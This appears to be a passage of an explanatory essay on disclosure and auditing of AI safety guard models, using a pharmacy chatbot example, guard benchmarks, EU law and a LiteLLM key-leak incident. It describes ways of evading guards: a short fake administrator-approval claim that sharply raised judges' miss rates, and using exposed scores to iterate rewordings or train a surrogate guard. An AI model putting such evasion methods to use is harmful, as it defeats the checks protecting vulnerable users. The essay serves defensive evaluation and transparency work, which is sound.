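This is slightly longer than any-guardrail's own example, which tests `valid` and then either prints a message or calls the main model. The difference is that `on_uncertain` and `on_error` have no defaults. If the developer leaves one out, Python raises an error at the program's first check, probably on the developer's own computer. With a default, the developer might first learn about the choice during an outage. A researcher comparing guards can set `on_error` to stop the program, so that a broken guard doesn't add false passes to the results.

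Developers can still switch guards by changing a name. The library could make switching safer by recording the kind of score each threshold applies to. If the pharmacy moved from a guard that returns calibrated probabilities to one that returns severities, the library would then block the old threshold of 0.1 and require a new one.

Many guards can't supply every field, but if all the fields are optional, vendors are more likely to leave them empty. It is better to require every field and allow an explicit "unknown", "not disclosed" or "not applicable". A deployer comparing two vendors would then see which one withholds its threshold. Wrapper maintainers would have more work, because they would need to find out what each guard can report and keep up as it changes.

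Storage is a smaller concern. The pharmacy's record is just over a kilobyte, so a million checks a day would produce just over a gigabyte. Most of that is repetition, since thousands of checks share the same policy, model and threshold. A deployer can store those settings once and put an identifier for them in each record, much as Uber does with its deployment snapshots.

No published study seems to have tested whether developers would use the additional fields, for instance by giving one group a boolean and another a full record and comparing the applications they build. Most might well read `result.action` and never open the record. They would still have had to decide what happens when the guard fails, and the record would be available if a customer complained.

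## What deployers and auditors need to know, and what to withhold

The guard record for the question about sleeping tablets would help the pharmacy fix its threshold. It would also help an attacker word a request to score just below that threshold, and it describes a customer who may be suicidal. The pharmacy therefore has to decide who sees which parts of the record.

The pharmacy, as the deployer, mostly needs general information about the guard: its rates of misses and false blocks at the threshold in use, the kinds of message it handles badly, and notice of any changes the vendor makes. An auditor needs the details of particular cases to retrace past decisions. A customer whose message the guard stopped needs to know which rule it applied and how to ask a person to review the decision, neither of which is explained by "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

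Appeals can also help the auditor. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show how a platform's own reversals can disprove its claims about accuracy. Suppose a platform promises that at most a share $b$ of its removals will be wrong. It removes $D$ posts and reverses $R$ of those removals on appeal, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the reversals were something other than real mistakes, such as gestures of goodwill. The platform has broken its promise if

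$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,R}{D}>b$$

In the example, a platform with a 3% limit on wrong removals removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. It has exceeded the limit unless more than 36% of the reversed removals were actually correct. This holds even though the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because wrong removals that nobody appeals can only raise the true error rate.

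The reviewer has to judge the same text under the same policy version, which an auditor can confirm only if the records identify both. A low number of reversals doesn't prove that the guard is accurate, since customers may not know that they can appeal. The method also works less well for harmful text that the guard missed. On a social network, other users can report a harmful post that stayed up, but someone who asked a chatbot for a lethal dose and got an answer has no reason to report it. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta present the theory but haven't tested it on real data.

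### OpenAI's information sheet

A deployer may learn little about error rates from a vendor's documentation. For example, OpenAI's information sheet of June 2026 reports accuracy as one number per category, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). It doesn't give the cutoffs behind the `flagged` field or how often that field is wrong.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that are flagged. Each threshold produces one pair of values. These are the pairs for the guard in the earlier example, which scored each of 1,000 messages 0.05, 0.30 or 0.80.

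| Messages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Those at 0.80 | 40/50 = 0.80 | 40/125 = 0.32 |
| Those at 0.30 and 0.80 | 85/200 = 0.425 | 85/125 = 0.68 |
| All of them | 125/1,000 = 0.125 | 125/125 = 1.00 |

A common way to calculate the area is to multiply each precision $P_k$ by the recall gained at that step:

$$\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k = 0.32\times0.80+0.36\times0.425+0.32\times0.125\approx 0.45$$

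The sum covers every threshold, so it doesn't indicate which one a deployer uses. Deployer A misses 68% of harmful messages at the threshold in the first row, while the pharmacy misses 32% at the threshold in the second. Both would find the same figure, 0.45, on the vendor's sheet.

AUPRC also depends on how common violations are in the test data. If only 2% of messages were harmful, the guard's AUPRC would fall from 0.45 to about 0.16, even if it treated harmful and harmless messages exactly as before. OpenAI doesn't give the share of violations in each category, so a reader can't tell whether the model is worse at detecting threatening harassment (0.637) than sexual content (0.950), or whether threatening harassment was just rarer in the test.

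OpenAI ran these tests on public data when it released the model in September 2024, and the figures cover text but not images. OpenAI warns in the sheet that its models may be biased about some demographic groups. It describes adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier version's training data, which raised average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. But it gives no error rates by group or language, so a deployer can't tell how large the remaining bias is.

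Adding the flag's miss rate and false block rate for each category would fill the largest gap. A deployer can estimate them without OpenAI's help, because the model is free to use and the sheet links to public test data. The deployer would still need to check those estimates against its own traffic.

### Ray's recipe for reporting a guard

Ray, whose paper on enforceable safety covers guards for AI agents, proposes a fuller standard. A report on a guard should state what information the guard received and give:

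- the whole curve of false blocks against misses, with the target point marked
- the uncertainty in both rates, including whether the guard can meet its target only by blocking everything
- the rewordings tested and how far they raised the miss rate
- for agents, the results of running the same tasks with and without the guard

Ray's experiments show why each item matters. In one, 23 models and guards classified 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. Ray then looked for a threshold for each model or guard that would miss at most 5% of attacks. In every case, the resulting threshold blocked all the instructions, because it was set on only about half of the 35 attacks, too few to support such a low rate. A vendor could truthfully advertise this result as a miss rate of zero. With a target of 10%, the model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

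Ray also added to each attack a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved it. Eight of the 11 judges tested clearly missed more attacks, with increases of 20 to 60 percentage points. Nova Pro's miss rate rose from 11% to 71%. The 11% figure, though correct, would have been of little use to a deployer with hostile users.

The runs with agents showed effects that no test on fixed messages could. Over 949 runs, one guard cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls and reduced task completion from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guard. Another five succeeded only with it, because a blocked action had led the agent to act differently afterward.

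A single miss rate and false-block rate can mislead even when nobody is attacking the guard itself. Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of violations in a set Ray assembled, with a false-block rate of 9%. It missed 46% of the attackers' goals, with a false-block rate of 10%. Its training covers harmful content, but an instruction to send someone's money elsewhere may not contain any harmful content.

The full recipe is a lot of work for a small vendor, and the agent runs are the expensive part. A vendor whose guard only screens chat messages could reasonably leave them out. Including the curve takes almost no extra work, since anyone who has calculated an AUPRC already has the points.

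### Checking verdicts without reading the messages

Some deployers can't measure error rates on their own traffic because they have promised customers that nobody will read their messages. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested whether a second model could estimate if a guard's verdicts are right. The three researchers, who work at Microsoft, did this in four steps:

1. They ran 13 public datasets through a guard and noted whether each verdict matched the dataset's label. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless text.
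2. They gave an evaluator model examples from 12 of the datasets, each with the text, the guard's verdict and whether it was right.
3. They tested the evaluator on the remaining dataset, to imitate traffic it had never seen.
4. They repeated this until each dataset had been the unseen one.

The study used three open guards but showed the evaluators only the verdicts, as if the guards were closed. The most accurate evaluators were versions of GPT-5.4 with ten examples in the prompt.

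| Guard | Guard's verdicts that were right | Best evaluator's judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% |

An evaluator that accepted every verdict would only match the middle column, so the second model adds something. But if you know a yes-or-no verdict and whether it is right, you also know the correct answer, so an evaluator that is right 84% of the time is equivalent to a guard that is right 84% of the time. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better judge than a guard with two billion parameters. If so, the deployer could consider using GPT-5.4 as the guard.

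Smaller evaluators returned a probability that the guard's verdict was right. These probabilities were poorly calibrated on unseen datasets, differing from how often the verdicts were right by at least 20 points on average. They were better at ranking verdicts by reliability. A deployer that accepted a 15% error rate among the verdicts it kept could keep the 37.5% to 52.0% with the highest probabilities, depending on the guard, and send the rest to a stronger guard.

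Stricter privacy rules may forbid even machines from reading the messages. For this case, Faulkner and colleagues reduced each message to a noisy fingerprint of 3,072 bits. At a 10% error rate, the evaluator could then keep 14.4% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and under 2% of those from the other two guards.

Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method for selective monitoring, not as a replacement for direct measurement. Their calibration results support that, because averaging unreliable probabilities doesn't give a reliable error rate. The evaluator also learned what counts as harmful from public datasets, so it would mark the pharmacy's guard wrong for following the pharmacy's own rule about babies' doses. No evaluator of this kind can recover the guard's threshold, policy or model version, so the vendor still has to disclose them.

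### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this disclosure. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would specify the details are unfinished.

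Three articles matter most for guards.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | Its instructions must cover expected accuracy, known circumstances that affect it, changes planned in advance and, where relevant, how to interpret the logs |
| 25 | Its provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs |

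The logging duty in the European Commission's *Article 12* is broad but vague. Logs must record events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use, which would presumably include a guard outage. But the article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, and even that list doesn't include a score, threshold or policy version. The provider of a hiring chatbot might therefore argue that it was enough to log the guard's result as "allowed".

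The European Commission's *Article 13* is closer to what a deployer needs, because it requires instructions that help deployers interpret the system's output. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, "including its metrics", but *Article 13* doesn't specify error rates at the threshold in use, so a provider could try to satisfy it with an AUPRC.

These duties reach a guard's vendor mainly through Article 25, when somebody builds the guard into a high-risk system. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a regulation think tank, already read the article as covering model suppliers. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, names AI models, but it exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components other than general-purpose AI models. The exemption would probably cover wrappers such as any-guardrail and the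 open-source version of LiteLLM, although much of the information is lost in such software. It is less clear whether an open guard fine-tuned from a general model still counts as "general-purpose".

Article 25 also covers a company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then disclose "known limitations and failure modes", which a deployer would want to know. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The article also protects trade secrets.

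The pharmacy's chatbot answers general questions about medicines and opening hours, so it probably isn't high-risk and none of these articles would apply. That could change if it calculated doses for individual patients and counted as a medical device.

According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act has required online platforms and other intermediaries to publish reports at least once a year since 17 February 2024. The reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, and they have used common templates since July 2025. If a social network uses a guard to remove posts, the guard's mistakes belong in those figures. The network, not the guard's vendor, has to report them, and a total for all automated moderation may not show how one guard performed. A pharmacy that runs a chatbot on its own website would normally have nothing to report, because it isn't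 hosting other people's posts.

As Agarwal and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't define "accuracy". It also doesn't require platforms to set an accuracy target in advance, and without one, the appeals figures can't show that a platform fell short.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight large platforms' first reports under the common templates, which cover the second half of 2025. It compares them with 630 million statements of reasons, the records that platforms file for individual moderation decisions. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. The paper also cites earlier studies in which platforms mostly gave "terms of service" as the ground for a decision without naming the provision. A user who wants to appeal then can't tell which rule was applied,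 and neither can a developer who receives only `policy_violation`.

### What attackers could use

One serious argument for disclosing much less is that scores show attackers which rewordings help. Suppose an attacker's request for a lethal dose scores 0.62, and one rewording lowers the score to 0.55. The attacker can keep that change and try others until the score falls below the threshold. If the attacker saw only "blocked" both times, they couldn't tell that the rewording had helped. With enough scores, an attacker could also train a copy of the guard and practise on it, outside the pharmacy's rate limits and logs.

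Policy text can also help attackers. The pharmacy lets its chatbot discuss overdose symptoms with a worried parent, so anyone who reads that exception knows to pose as one. A list of the guard's weak spots is more dangerous. If the pharmacy announced that its guard misses half of harmful messages in Welsh, some people would switch to Welsh to get past it.

These are good reasons to keep scores, detailed rules and weak spots from a chatbot's users, but much weaker reasons to keep a vendor's customers uninformed. Ray chose the 16-token approval claim in advance, without tuning it to any judge's scores, and it still worked on most judges. Anyone can download an open guard and read its probabilities. OpenAI gives exact scores to any developer who uses its free service but withholds the error rates, which would help an attacker far less because a miss rate of 20%, for example, doesn't show which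 messages get through.

Knowing a guard model's threshold is only slightly useful to someone who can't see its scores. It is more useful if the model can be downloaded, because an attacker could then privately test messages against the pharmacy's exact cutoff. The pharmacy should therefore probably withhold its threshold from the public but share it with auditors.

### Secrets in LiteLLM's guard logs

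Detailed records can also leak private data without any attacker. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, describes a high-severity fault in which the gateway's guard logs could contain customers' access keys. It happened like this:

1. An application sent LiteLLM a request whose headers contained an API key in plain text.
2. LiteLLM kept the headers with its internal data while it handled the request.
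3. A custom guard returned that whole set of data as its result, instead of a short verdict.
4. LiteLLM logged the guard's result without removing the headers.

The key could then appear in LiteLLM's spending logs, where administrators could see it, and in OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see it. It could leak only if the guard returned the secret fields, LiteLLM logged them through its standard route, and someone had access to the logs. The fault didn't let outsiders bypass authentication. LiteLLM lists the fault's duration as unknown.

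LiteLLM fixed the fault in version 1.82.3. It advised users with such guards to upgrade, check their stored logs, replace any keys that might have appeared there and limit who can see the logs.

The incident points to a risk in the `original_output` field of the pharmacy's guard record. The field is valuable because it preserves what a parser may have misread, but if a wrapper copies the guard's entire response, the field may include data its developers didn't anticipate. A safer wrapper copies only the parts on an explicit list, such as the generated text and the two logits. The generated text still needs protection, because a guard that explains its reasoning may quote the customer.

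### Who should see what

One solution is to give different people different parts of the record. At its simplest, everyone gets hashes and version numbers, deployers also get scores, and authorised auditors can also see the messages. A workable version for the pharmacy might look like this:

| Information | Public | Deployer's safety staff | Authorised auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and model versions, policy hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
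| Error rates at the threshold in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule behind a decision | The customer affected | Yes | Yes |
| Scores, threshold, full policy and weak spots | No | Yes | Yes |
| Message text and guard's original output | Customer's own message | For reviews and appeals | For cases under investigation |

A published policy hash lets outsiders see that the rules changed on a certain day without seeing the rules.

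Hashes of customers' messages should not be public. Anyone can compute the hash of "How many sleeping tablets are dangerous?" and search the published records for a match. A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can compute it without a secret key. The pharmacy can share that key with the auditor. Request numbers and exact times should also stay private, since someone who knows when a relative used the chatbot could find the relative's entry.

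A vendor can restrict scores to deployers only if it knows who its deployers are. If anyone can join a free service, an attacker can become a "deployer" in a few minutes. Hiding the scores would hurt honest customers more than attackers, so the vendor would do better to limit how fast new accounts can send requests and watch for long runs of near-identical messages. It can share weak spots, along with notices of changes, only with customers it has checked, under a confidentiality agreement. Without the vendor's help, a deployer can use a harmless marker to test whether detections lead to blocks.

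Access to messages is the hardest part to settle. The auditor may need the text to judge whether 0.30 was a sensible score, but keeping every conversation in case somebody complains means storing people's medical worries. The pharmacy could encrypt the messages and delete them after a fixed period, except those that someone has appealed or reported. Six months would be a reasonable period, since the Digital Services Act gives users of platforms that long to complain. The pharmacy should also log each time anyone, including its own staff, opens a message.

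A customer who complains in the seventh month, after the text is gone, may never find out whether the guard was right. The pharmacy should state the deadline in the refusal message, next to the reason and the link for appeals.
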